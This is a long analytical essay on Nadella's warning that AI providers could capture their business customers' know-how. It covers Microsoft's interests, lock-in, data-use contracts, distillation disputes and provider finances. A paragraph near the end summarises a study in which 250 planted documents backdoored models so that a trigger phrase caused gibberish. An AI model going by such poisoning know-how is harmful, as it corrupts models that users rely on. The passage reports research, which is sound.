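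Suppose one of the ten insurers has unusually good adjusters. They settle business claims faster and with fewer disputes, so business customers pay this insurer $3 million a year more than they would pay any other. If the other nine then buy a model that does the job as well as those adjusters, customers no longer have a reason to pay extra. The insurer loses the $3 million a year, whether one company sells the model or ten do.

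| Yearly gain or loss | Many rival sellers | One seller |
|---|---|---|
| Model sellers, after computing costs | about $0 | nearly +$80 million |
| Policyholders, from cheaper claims work | about +$80 million | about $0 |
| Business customers who used to pay extra | +$3 million | +$3 million |
| The insurer with the best adjusters | −$3 million | −$3 million |

The adjusters don't appear in the table, though their pay made up most of the $100 million that the insurers used to spend. So an industry can be hollowed out even if the model providers earn almost nothing, because the gain has gone to the industry's customers. Competition among providers addresses Nadella's worry about value capture, since it protects the insurer from a high bill. It doesn't address his worry about commoditisation, because it also makes the insurer's special skill cheaper for its rivals to buy.

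Real markets will usually fall between the two columns. Suppose the second column also included an open-weight model that costs $2 million to run but makes mistakes that cost each insurer another $1 million a year. The single seller could then charge at most about $3 million. If the mistakes cost $6 million, it could charge about $8 million. How much a leading provider can keep therefore depends on how much worse the best cheap alternative is at the particular job, which could differ greatly between claims and drug research.

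### What the model providers say

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have replied directly to Nadella's essay. But their chief executives have made parts of the opposing case elsewhere, and they agree with him on some points.

Customers could gain as AI gets cheaper. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Wheatley reported that in August 2026 Altman predicted the greatest boom in new small businesses ever seen, though he admitted it would come later than he once believed. He also said he worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. Wheatley took this as a dig at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants governments to regulate AI more strictly.

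If Altman is right about small businesses, the value will spread widely, but established companies may not benefit. A two-person insurance brokerage with an excellent AI model could take business from one with 200 staff.

The record is less comforting for software companies that build on the providers' platforms. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech Company*, Altman described a growing bundle of consumer products alongside the API business. Thompson asked which would be worth more in five years, a site with a billion daily users or the best model, and Altman chose the site. This is close to Teece's view, with OpenAI as the owner of the complementary asset. Nadella argued in the November interview that providers have a reason to limit how far they compete with their own customers, because a provider that tries to own every category will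 have no API business left.

The providers base their argument for concentrated investment on how models improve. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it, so each equal step up costs several times as much as the last. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), by Amodei, gives an example in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. When better methods make training cheaper, he wrote, companies spend the savings on a smarter model. On this account, few companies will ever be able to afford to train frontier models, while everyone else can buy last year's level of ability at ever lower prices.

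The cost of training is a problem for the opposing case, however. A seller that charges an insurer $2 million for $2 million of computing recovers none of its training costs. Sellers can't do this for long unless someone else pays for new models, such as a government or a chip company that gives models away to sell more chips. Otherwise some sellers will drop out, and those that remain will be able to charge more. Competition could still leave customers with most of the saving, but a market in which many frontier providers all charge little more than the cost of computing is unlikely to last.

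Amodei doesn't argue that the market will spread the value. He spent most of 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, though Lichtenberg (2026) reported that he changed that account at a press briefing on financial services in May 2026. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and the political influence that would come with them (Fortune, 2026).

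## Microsoft's own interest and the charge that dependence would only move

Many of Nadella's critics agree with him about the danger but distrust his advice, because a company that follows it will probably buy much of what it needs from Microsoft. Battelle Media called this convenient. "The frontier lab may not eat everything. The platform might," wrote Stuart Winter-Tear, an independent adviser on AI, in Unhyped AI's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable*. He thinks Nadella is right about the model providers but is also making the case for a different kind of concentration.

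### What Microsoft owns and earns

Microsoft owns about 25% of OpenAI, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report for the year to June. Press reports often give 27%, as CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* does, but Microsoft's share has shrunk as OpenAI has raised money from others. By the end of June, Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation that month, a quarter of the company would be worth about $213 billion.

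OpenAI is also a very large customer. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from it in the year to June, including a share of OpenAI's revenue. In the quarter to 30 September 2026, it took in $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, pointed out that this was more than Microsoft made from any of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows PC licences and Surface devices. According to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. OpenAI has promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, though a contract change in April 2026 also let it use Amazon's cloud.

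Microsoft rarely publishes its AI revenue. Its latest figure came in April, when Microsoft (2026) announced that its AI business had passed an annual revenue rate of $37 billion, up 123% on the year before. Bloomberg used that growth rate to estimate AI revenue of about $34 billion for the year to June. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* explained that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of that estimate, much of it in payments for computing.

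Microsoft also put $5 billion into Anthropic, and Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reported a gain of $3.2 billion on that stake in the June quarter. It has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, as well as its own MAI models, which it says do some jobs as well as the frontier models at a much lower cost. State of AI's *Microsoft Is Reducing Its Dependence on Frontier Models* (2026) collected several of these claims, including one that a tuned MAI model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on quality in work with the consultancy McKinsey, at a tenth of the cost. As with the Land O'Lakes demonstration, Microsoft chose which results to report.

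Microsoft's largest bet is on data centres. Its capital spending in the September quarter was $45.2 billion, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. That is almost half of the quarter's $92.3 billion revenue. The company now plans to spend about $175 billion in calendar 2026. Huamani (2026) explained in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* that the figure fell from $190 billion because of an accounting change and that the plan itself was the same. Microsoft had also signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres.

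Microsoft has to earn enough from all this capacity to cover its cost. It will if thousands of companies train and run their own AI on Azure, but it will have a serious problem if one provider takes most of the business and moves it to Amazon's data centres. Nadella therefore has a strong commercial reason to want the world he describes, whether or not he believes in it.

### The remedy and the price list

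Each part of Nadella's remedy matches something Microsoft sells. Foundry is a service for building and managing AI applications. Frontier Tuning uses reinforcement learning to train a model within the limits a customer sets for its data, and Copilot Studio is a tool for making agents.

| What Nadella tells companies to have | What Microsoft sells |
|---|---|
| Private evaluations | Foundry |
| A private reinforcement learning environment | Frontier Tuning |
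| A searchable store of what the company knows | Microsoft 365 and its AI layer for company data |
| Models that are easy to replace | A catalogue of more than 11,000, including MAI |
| Agents that work under the company's control | Copilot Studio, with Microsoft's identity and security software |
| Computing for all of it | Azure |

By the autumn, Microsoft was using the essay's language to promote its business. In his annual letter, covered in Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy* (2026), Nadella said the company was "building a frontier ecosystem". A few days later, in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, he described the company's work as helping organisations "build and own their own intelligence".

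Cheap models help a company like Microsoft that sells the other products customers need to use them. Suppose an insurer will pay up to $5 million a year for a system that handles claims. If the model costs $4 million, at most $1 million is left for the cloud, agent software and security. If competition cuts the model's price to $1 million, up to $4 million is left for them. Microsoft can therefore do well without the best model, as long as no other company's model is so good that customers will pay almost anything for it.

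The reports about DeepSeek in June 2026 are consistent with this. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of very cheap open-weight models, and OpenAI and Anthropic accuse it of copying their work. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* reported that Microsoft was considering hosting a version of DeepSeek's model, which would put pressure on both companies' prices. That same week, Hess (2026), in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella warns against AI profits being absorbed*, reported that Nadella predicted the next phase of the industry would rely more on cheaper models. Hosting the model was a smaller step than it sounded, because Azure's catalogue had included an earlier DeepSeek model since January 2025.

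According to the June reports, Microsoft was only considering offering a DeepSeek model. When The Next Web listed outside suppliers of models to GitHub Copilot in early August, the list included Moonshot, another Chinese developer, but not DeepSeek. So Microsoft was willing to offer its customers a cheap Chinese model. The DeepSeek idea was still awkward for Nadella, because he was warning companies about models that absorb other people's expertise while his company considered selling one that Microsoft's own partners say was made that way.

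### Where the lock-in would go

The more serious objection is that Nadella's remedy would only move the dependence, which would be true even if he had no financial interest. A company depends on whoever holds its evaluations, traces, memory and agent software. Nadella's remedy keeps these outside the model, but someone still has to run the system that holds them. If a single vendor runs all of it, the company may need years to replace that vendor, even though it can replace the model in a week. The vendor then has the pricing power that the model provider used to have.

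Economists measure lock-in by the cost of leaving. Suppose an insurer would have to spend $3 million to rebuild its claims system elsewhere and expects to use the system for five years. Its current vendor can charge up to about $600,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the insurer money. The calculation is the same whether the vendor trains models or runs a cloud.

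The objection applies only if one vendor holds most of the pieces and those pieces are hard to move. A company that keeps its evaluations on its own servers, buys its agent software from a specialist and rents computing from two clouds is much less dependent on any one vendor. But it also has to manage three or four contracts and make the parts work together, so many companies will prefer to buy everything from Microsoft.

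Winter-Tear compares such an ecosystem to a toll road. Many businesses can prosper along the road, and they may create more value than its owner collects. That is all Nadella's definition of a platform requires, but the owner still sets the toll. State of AI suggests that companies apply to Microsoft the test Nadella recommends for model providers, by asking whether their progress would survive if they removed Microsoft's layer.

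*Copilot is the new Internet Explorer*, in the Washington Examiner, makes the harshest version of the charge. It responds to Nadella's July essay, in which he told companies to put less weight on the model and more on the harness around it. The article calls this a false choice between depending on an AI company and depending on the infrastructure around its model, which here means Microsoft. The headline refers to the 1990s, when Microsoft built Internet Explorer into Windows and used its contracts with computer makers to keep out a rival, Netscape. An American appeals court ruled in 2001 that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its Windows monopoly.

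The comparison is fair in one respect, since Microsoft can again put a new product in front of people who already use an old one all day. But Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers at the time, and Microsoft has no comparable position in AI. GitHub Copilot lost most of its market share to newer rivals even though Microsoft owns GitHub. Companies also have somewhat more choice than the article suggests, because a company that can find and pay the engineers can build its loop with open-weight models and software from several sellers.

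None of this weakens Nadella's warning. If anything, it extends the warning to Microsoft, because a cloud company that holds every insurer's traces is in much the same position as a model provider that holds them. Voters who wouldn't accept three model companies owning the know-how of whole industries might also object to three cloud companies owning it. The lock-in objection does weaken the remedy, at least in the form Microsoft sells.

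### Trying to replace Microsoft

Customers can also apply Nadella's company veteran test to Microsoft. If the insurer with 500 test claims built its whole loop on Microsoft's products and then wanted to leave, how much could it take with it?

The insurer can copy the test claims anywhere. It can also move the notes in the knowledge base, which are ordinary text, though it would have to set up the search system again. It should be able to keep the adjusters' corrections too, if it has kept its own copies. The record of what the agent did before each correction is harder to move, because its format depends on the agent software and another vendor's tools may not be able to read it.

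The practice environment is harder to move because the insurer's engineers wrote it for one training service and would have to rewrite part of it for another. Permissions may take longest to move. An agent that settles claims needs rules for which files it may open, which payments it can make and whose approval it needs above a certain amount. In a company that uses Microsoft's identity software, those rules are tied to the accounts of every employee and every other agent.

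The trained model matters most, because Nadella defines token capital as a set of weights. Microsoft's deep customisation works only with its MAI models. State of AI noted that other hosting companies, including Fireworks AI and Baseten, also offer MAI models, so the insurer could probably rent the same basic model elsewhere. But the basic model hasn't learned anything from the insurer's adjusters. Unless the contract lets the insurer take its tuned weights and run them elsewhere, the insurer would have to train the model again from its stored corrections, and would have no tuned model until it finished. An insurer that tuned an open-weight model on its own machines wouldn't have this problem.

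In a comment, a reader of Unhyped AI proposed a stricter test of whether Microsoft could help a customer replace Microsoft within a quarter. The deadline improves on Nadella's version, because a customer with five years and enough money can replace almost any supplier.

Regulators have looked at how hard it is to leave Microsoft, though mostly for older products. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded an investigation of cloud computing and found that Microsoft's licensing terms disadvantage Amazon and Google in competing for customers who want to run Microsoft software in the cloud. Microsoft disputed the finding. Two months later the European Commission made Microsoft's promises about Teams, its chat and meeting software, legally binding. Microsoft has to sell Office packages without Teams at a lower price and let customers take their Teams messages to a competitor.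 The Commission did not rule that Microsoft had broken the law.

Neither case was about AI agents, but the British one concerned the mechanism Nadella's critics fear, in which a company uses software its customers already depend on to steer them towards its cloud. The Teams case is relevant to what customers can export. The Commission acted five years after Slack, a rival, complained, so a company that puts its corrections and agents into a proprietary system today shouldn't count on a regulator to get them out quickly.

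### What the self-interest proves

MBI Deep Dives' *Owning the Hill* agrees that Nadella is "talking his book", an investors' phrase for recommending what one has already bet on, but argues that he is right anyway. That is a sound reply to anyone who rejects the essay because of who wrote it, since readers can check an argument even when its author stands to gain from it. Nadella's interest matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Microsoft's own results for its MAI models or his assurance that companies that start early will stay ahead.

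MBI Deep Dives also gives a reason for private evaluations that doesn't depend on trusting Nadella. A provider decides how much computing its model uses on each answer, and the customer pays for it. For example, an insurer might use a model that settles claims correctly 80% of the time with 10 cents of computing per claim, or 82% of the time with 40 cents. At a 25% markup, the provider earns 2.5 cents on the shorter answer and 10 cents on the longer one. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents per claim to the insurer, the longer answer is worth 4 cents more but costs 37.5 cents more. The provider would still rather sell the longer answer, and an insurer that doesn't run its own tests may never notice that it is overpaying.

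The same reasoning applies to Microsoft, which bills for much of Azure by use. Copilot's flat fee creates the opposite temptation, because Microsoft keeps more of the fee when it answers with a cheaper model. It already sends requests in its own products to MAI whenever it judges that MAI does at least as well as the alternative. A customer with its own evaluation can check that judgment. Such an evaluation carries the least risk of lock-in of anything Nadella recommends, because a file of old claims can be used with any supplier.

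Microsoft's defenders can also point to the choice it offers. GitHub Copilot has models from Anthropic, Google and xAI as well as Microsoft's own. In July Microsoft told investors that it would bring models from Mistral, a French developer, to its Sovereign Cloud, where customers can run them on systems they control, including ones with no outside connection. The Mistral arrangement answers the critics better because it gives customers some control over where the models run. Offering many models only makes it easier to switch between them, which the critics never doubted Microsoft would allow.

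Microsoft can also influence which model people choose. In a memo reported in the summer, Jay Parikh, who runs one of its engineering groups, told staff to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in GitHub Copilot because this "helps us get greater value from our token investment". The memo applied only to Microsoft employees, but the company has the same financial reason to steer its customers.

The last reply is that Nadella is arguing against Microsoft's interest as a shareholder. If a few providers captured most of the value, OpenAI would surely be one of them, and each $100 billion added to its valuation would raise the value of Microsoft's stake by about $25 billion. This reply has some force, but not much, because Microsoft could lose far more as a software company than it would gain as an investor. Its revenue in the year to June was $331.8 billion, and about 93% of that came from customers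 other than OpenAI. Many of them pay for office software, servers and cloud services that a dominant model provider could learn to replace. Microsoft has invested in several possible outcomes, so its investments are a poor guide to which one Nadella expects.

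## Do AI models absorb what their business customers know?

In June, Nadella assumed that models learn from the companies that use them. He explained how he thinks this happens in a second essay, "The Reverse Information Paradox", posted on X on 12 July 2026. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 6.2 million views by the next day. Outsiders can check the claim that models learn from customers better than most of Nadella's others, because providers put in writing what they will do with a customer's data.

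### Arrow's paradox in reverse

The title refers to a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that free markets spend too little on research, partly because information is hard to sell. Suppose a chemist offers a drug maker a cheaper way to make a painkiller. The drug maker can't judge what the method is worth until the chemist explains it, and after that the company no longer needs to pay. A patent solves much of this problem because the chemist can publish the method and still charge for its use.

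Nadella thinks companies that buy AI have to reveal what they know to get much use from it. For example, an insurer that wants good answers has to give the model its claims, its rules and its adjusters' corrections, so it gives up knowledge as well as money. He calls this information "exhaust" and says it leaks "trace by trace, correction by correction, eval by eval". He wants a boundary around each company that this information can't cross without the company's consent.

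The comparison is less exact than the name suggests, because Arrow's chemist has to reveal the method before there is a deal, while the insurer signs a contract before it sends anything. Companies already share secrets with outsiders on those terms. An accounting firm may audit two rival insurers, and the insurers accept this because the firm would be ruined if it passed anything on. Sharing its knowledge with an AI provider therefore harms the insurer only if the provider uses what it sees to serve other customers. Whether the provider does this depends on what the contract allows and whether the insurer could detect a breach.

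### What the contracts allow

By default, the main providers don't train their models on what business customers send or receive. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, dated 17 June 2025, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quoted that sentence and found the terms still in place when it last checked, on 21 October 2026. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promised not to use customers' content "to develop or improve the Services" unless they explicitly agreed. Its current business terms date from 1 January 2026, and a week later OpenAI (2026) repeated on its website that it doesn't train on business data by default.

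Personal accounts are different. The table compares the two kinds of account, with Google's and Microsoft's terms as they stood in 2025.

| Provider | Business accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No training by default | Training unless the user turns it off |
| Anthropic | No training by default | Training if the user's settings allow it |
| Google | No training without the customer's permission | Training on Gemini chats unless the user turns off saved activity |
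| Microsoft | No training of foundation models on Microsoft 365 Copilot data | Training on Copilot chats in many countries unless the user opts out |

Anthropic says users of personal accounts can choose whether their data is used for training, but according to Terms.Law, the setting is on unless they turn it off. An insurance adjuster who pastes a claim into a personal account can therefore give an AI provider material that the insurer's own contract would have protected. Samsung restricted ChatGPT in 2023 after engineers put confidential source code into it.

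Nadella wrote that providers "reserve the right to learn from customer usage and interaction data". This is accurate for two smaller sources, feedback and usage data, but the default terms say the opposite about business prompts and responses. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* went further, saying that the laboratories are "quietly amassing a fortune in other companies' know-how", but gave no evidence that they do this with business accounts.

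Feedback is the more important of the two, since Nadella considers corrections the most valuable part of the exhaust. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when someone at a business clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It first removes the link to the customer's identity, and it leaves out files from connected systems unless someone has copied their text into the chat. The ban on training still covers an adjuster who types "the plaster needs six weeks to dry", but if the adjuster also clicks thumbs-down, Anthropic may use the whole exchange. The owner of a business account can switch the button off, so an insurer can quickly prevent this if somebody there knows about it.

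OpenAI also lets API customers opt in to sharing data, for example by giving feedback in its testing tool. In 2025 it gave some customers free tokens every day in return for sharing their traffic. Those customers gave OpenAI knowledge as well as money, much as Nadella describes, but they had agreed to it and got a discount.

### Learning from usage without reading the answers

A provider can learn a lot from its customers' behaviour even if it never trains on their text. It might notice that insurers send millions of photographs of damaged roofs and often ask the model to try again. Based on that, it could pay roofers and adjusters to write examples of how to assess a roof. Training on those examples would make the next model better at roof claims without using any customer's files.

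Providers do study usage in this way. In September 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of about a million exchanges from API customers, using software to sort them by task. Anthropic reported that customers delegated the work to the model in 77% of the exchanges. A promise not to train on customers' content doesn't rule out this kind of analysis.

In September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported on the dispute over this kind of data in *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*. A Chinese-language summary by 李, *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*, says OpenAI and Anthropic both collect some metadata (data about how customers use a service). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company uses some of this metadata to improve its models, including the one that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.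 Customers worried that even after OpenAI removes names, the data might record how their employees use software.

A contract could limit this too, but only in part, because a provider has to count tokens to bill customers and needs some record of failures to keep the service running. A large customer might negotiate a ban on using such records for product development, but a small insurer that accepts the standard terms probably can't.

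### Retention and the trouble with checking

Keeping data is different from training on it, though people confused the two in 2026. Some companies had negotiated *zero data retention*, under which a provider doesn't keep prompts or responses after answering. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it began keeping all prompts and responses for these models for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that this policy overrode existing zero-retention agreements, even for customers who reached the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic justified the policy by citing the "substantial increase in model capabilities", and did not claim a right to train on the stored data.

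Several customers still limited their use of Fable. According to 李's summary, Nvidia used it only for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and kept its own Nemotron models for monitoring its supply chain. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American government contractor, barred the model from work on its own cybersecurity software. Palantir stopped offering Fable to clients and asked for a zero-retention promise that Anthropic could never revoke. An American electricity company that couldn't get such a promise dropped its plan to test Fable on the grid but kept using Anthropic's products in finance and human resources.

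These companies were guarding against a risk, since the reports describe no case in which a model had learned a customer's secrets. But they had good reason to be cautious, because a provider had just changed a promise that customers thought was settled. Forlini (2026) reported in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that the two laboratories were competing over zero retention by October. Anthropic had already offered to let some customers store the logs themselves, and on 23 November Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

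A customer will find it hard to check whether a provider keeps its promise about training. An insurer could invent a roofing part called a Marlow clip, mention it in thousands of prompts and ask next year's model what it is. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak, but the model could fail this test and still have learned how the insurer's adjusters reason. Independent audits of OpenAI's security and confidentiality controls are useful, but a customer still has to trust the provider about what goes into a training run.

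The penalty for breaking the promise may also be smaller than the damage. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If an insurer pays OpenAI $1 million a year and loses an advantage worth $3 million a year through a careless breach, it can recover at most $1 million. A provider caught breaking the promise on purpose would face unlimited claims and probably lose many of its business customers, so it has a strong reason not to. An accidental breach or a later change to the terms seems a more serious risk.

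Companies other than the model provider may also see the data. Many businesses use a model through an application whose seller has its own terms. PPC Land reported that HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-management software, published new terms on 1 July 2026 and withdrew them four days later. Customers had objected to how HubSpot's AI training setting interacted with another feature, which drew on participating accounts to build a shared commercial dataset. An insurer that checks only OpenAI's contract could miss a leak at its claims-software supplier.

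### Three routes that a customer can't close

AI providers already pay experts to teach their models. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models so its AI could learn the work of junior bankers. At that rate, hiring 100 insurance adjusters for 200 hours each would cost $3 million. An insurer's contract covers only its own information, and OpenAI's confidentiality clause exempts anything OpenAI develops without using the customer's information.

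Public text is just as hard to keep out of AI training. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists publicly available internet material and data from outside partners among the company's training sources. A publisher can try to block the software that collects web pages or sue over copyright, but an insurer has neither option for a textbook someone else wrote.

Former employees are harder to restrict. An adjuster with 20 years of experience can leave an insurer and sell that judgment to a company that makes training data. A confidentiality agreement can forbid the adjuster from sharing client files or a secret pricing formula, but it generally can't prevent the use of ordinary professional skill.

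People who share their professional skills with an AI company can easily share an employer's secrets too. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs, including documents and spreadsheets, so that it could compare AI agents with human professionals. OpenAI told them to remove confidential information first, but the contractors have to decide what counts as confidential. They may be wrong, and the employer may never find out. If the insurer's documents leaked this way, it would have a legal claim against the contractor and perhaps against OpenAI, but its customer contract with OpenAI wouldn't have prevented the leak.

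Nadella's proposed boundary would do nothing about any of these routes, because it protects only what a company sends to a model.

### The complaint about distillation

Nadella's July essay also accuses the providers of a double standard over *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An insurer could ask a frontier model to settle 100,000 old claims and explain its reasons, then train a small open-weight model to give the same answers. Processing each claim would then cost far less. But OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids customers from using outputs to develop models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services", and ConductAtlas quotes a similar ban from Anthropic's terms. Nadella called it "ironic" that companies claim the right to train on everyone else's public work but restrict what customers do with the results.

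They claim *fair use*, the rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The courts have partly agreed. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

Providers restrict distillation partly because a rival that trains on a frontier model's answers can copy much of its ability at a fraction of the cost, making it harder for the original developer to recover its investment. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argued that models copied this way may lack the original's protections against misuse, such as helping with cyberattacks, and that they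 weaken American export controls on AI chips. The Decoder describes bans on distillation as aimed mainly at Chinese AI companies.

These are good reasons to stop a competitor from copying a model wholesale, but they are much weaker against an insurer that wants a small model for its own claims. The insurer probably isn't competing with OpenAI, though the wording of the terms leaves room for argument, especially as OpenAI sells more products for particular kinds of work. The earlier terms were clearer. OpenAI (2023) expressly let customers use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models and to build models that sort or classify data, as long as they didn't distribute the models they built.

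A provider can reply that its customers agreed to the restriction, while people who wrote web pages usually had no contract with it. That legal difference is real, but it doesn't answer Nadella's point about fairness, since most of those writers never agreed to the training. But Microsoft is in a poor position to complain, because the consumer terms it introduced in September 2023 forbade people to use its AI services, or data from them, to train any other AI service, even one that didn't compete with Microsoft's.

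The ban also affects the learning loop less than Nadella implies. An adjuster's corrections and the final settlement are the insurer's own work, so the insurer can train a model on them without copying the frontier model's answers. The ban matters mainly if the insurer takes the cheaper route of training on those answers, and then only if the resulting model competes with the provider's.

### How well AI picks up tacit skill

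PPC Land noted that Nadella cites no measurement of how much know-how passes from customers to providers. But there is good evidence that a model can learn from skilled workers what they never wrote in a manual. *Generative AI at Work*, the best-known study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025), covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. The agents answered technical questions by text chat, and the company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies they could use, change or ignore.

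An outside AI company had built the assistant on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and trained it further on the support company's past chats. The training took account of which chats came from the best agents, so the assistant would favour what those agents did. The support company introduced the assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with similar agents who didn't yet.

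On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The gains went mostly to the least skilled, with an increase of 34% for novices and low-skilled agents in the 2023 working paper. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

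Some of this could have happened because the model writes fluent English. But the researchers also found that weaker agents began to write more like the strong ones. When the assistant stopped working temporarily, agents who had used it still did better than they had at the start, which suggests they had learned from it. Both results fit the idea that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, where each agent had little experience but the system still had enough examples.

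The study therefore supports Nadella's claim that AI can record and share tacit knowledge. It also supports Downes's objection. The best agents supplied the most useful examples and gained very little from the assistant, while their employer got more work from the other agents. But the knowledge came from one company's chats and went back to that company's staff. The researchers didn't test whether the AI supplier could have sold the same skill to a competitor, which is what Nadella fears.

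More recent evidence suggests that models can learn professional work without access to any particular employer's files. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals averaging 14 years' experience create 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Other experts then compared the models' work with human professionals' work without knowing which was which. They judged the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professionals in almost half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 71% for its new GPT-5.2. If the providers kept their promises about business data, they reached this level using the public web, hired experts and other sources of their own.

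*GDPval* also tested GPT-5 with some prompts cut to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to find the right data and how to approach the job. GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context, which an employee would often know from working at the company. The test covered one model on artificial tasks, so it doesn't measure how much a real company's private knowledge is worth, but the result fits Levie's view that companies will have to compete on context.

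A model might still learn such details quickly if a provider did train on them. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to train a model to produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones had trained on far more text. Producing gibberish in response to a phrase is much easier than judging a claim, so the result gives only limited support to Nadella's remark that a model needs just a few samples. Still, a company shouldn't count on its files having no effect just because the model also trains on trillions of other words.

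An AI provider can get some of an insurer's knowledge without that insurer's data. Thousands of adjusters know how to recognise an inflated repair bill, so a provider can easily buy that skill. But only one insurer may know that a certain builder's estimates in a certain town always come out 15% too high. A provider would need that insurer's data or a former employee to learn this, so a good contract gives the knowledge real protection. How much the contract protects the business as a whole depends on how much of its advantage comes from knowledge that no one else has.

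## Who keeps the money: prices, margins and market shares

If a few models were already taking most of the returns from AI, the companies that sell those models should be reporting the profits. So far OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent providers, have had enormous revenue but almost no profit. Anthropic's figures are better documented because it had to publish accounts before it could sell shares to the public in November 2026. Most of OpenAI's figures come from documents that journalists saw.

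### Fast growth, little profit

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025 and about $22 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The table shows quarterly figures in billions of dollars. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research.

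| 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic, operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI, revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | about 10 |
| OpenAI, operating result | −9.3 | −12.3 | −10.9 (adjusted) |

OpenAI's latest adjusted operating loss, about $10.9 billion, leaves out some costs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reported a second-quarter loss of $10.1 billion on the same basis. So OpenAI lost about $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the spring and about $1.10 in the summer. It expects to break even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, according to 张's *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of its second quarter.

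Anthropic is much closer to making money. Its filing shows a net loss of $104.0 billion for the nine months, but $94.3 billion of that is an accounting effect. Investors had lent it money that would turn into shares, and when the shares became more valuable, accounting rules counted the increase as a loss. In a passage of the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss to renting $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and to setting aside $2.0 billion in shares to match its employees' donations to charity.

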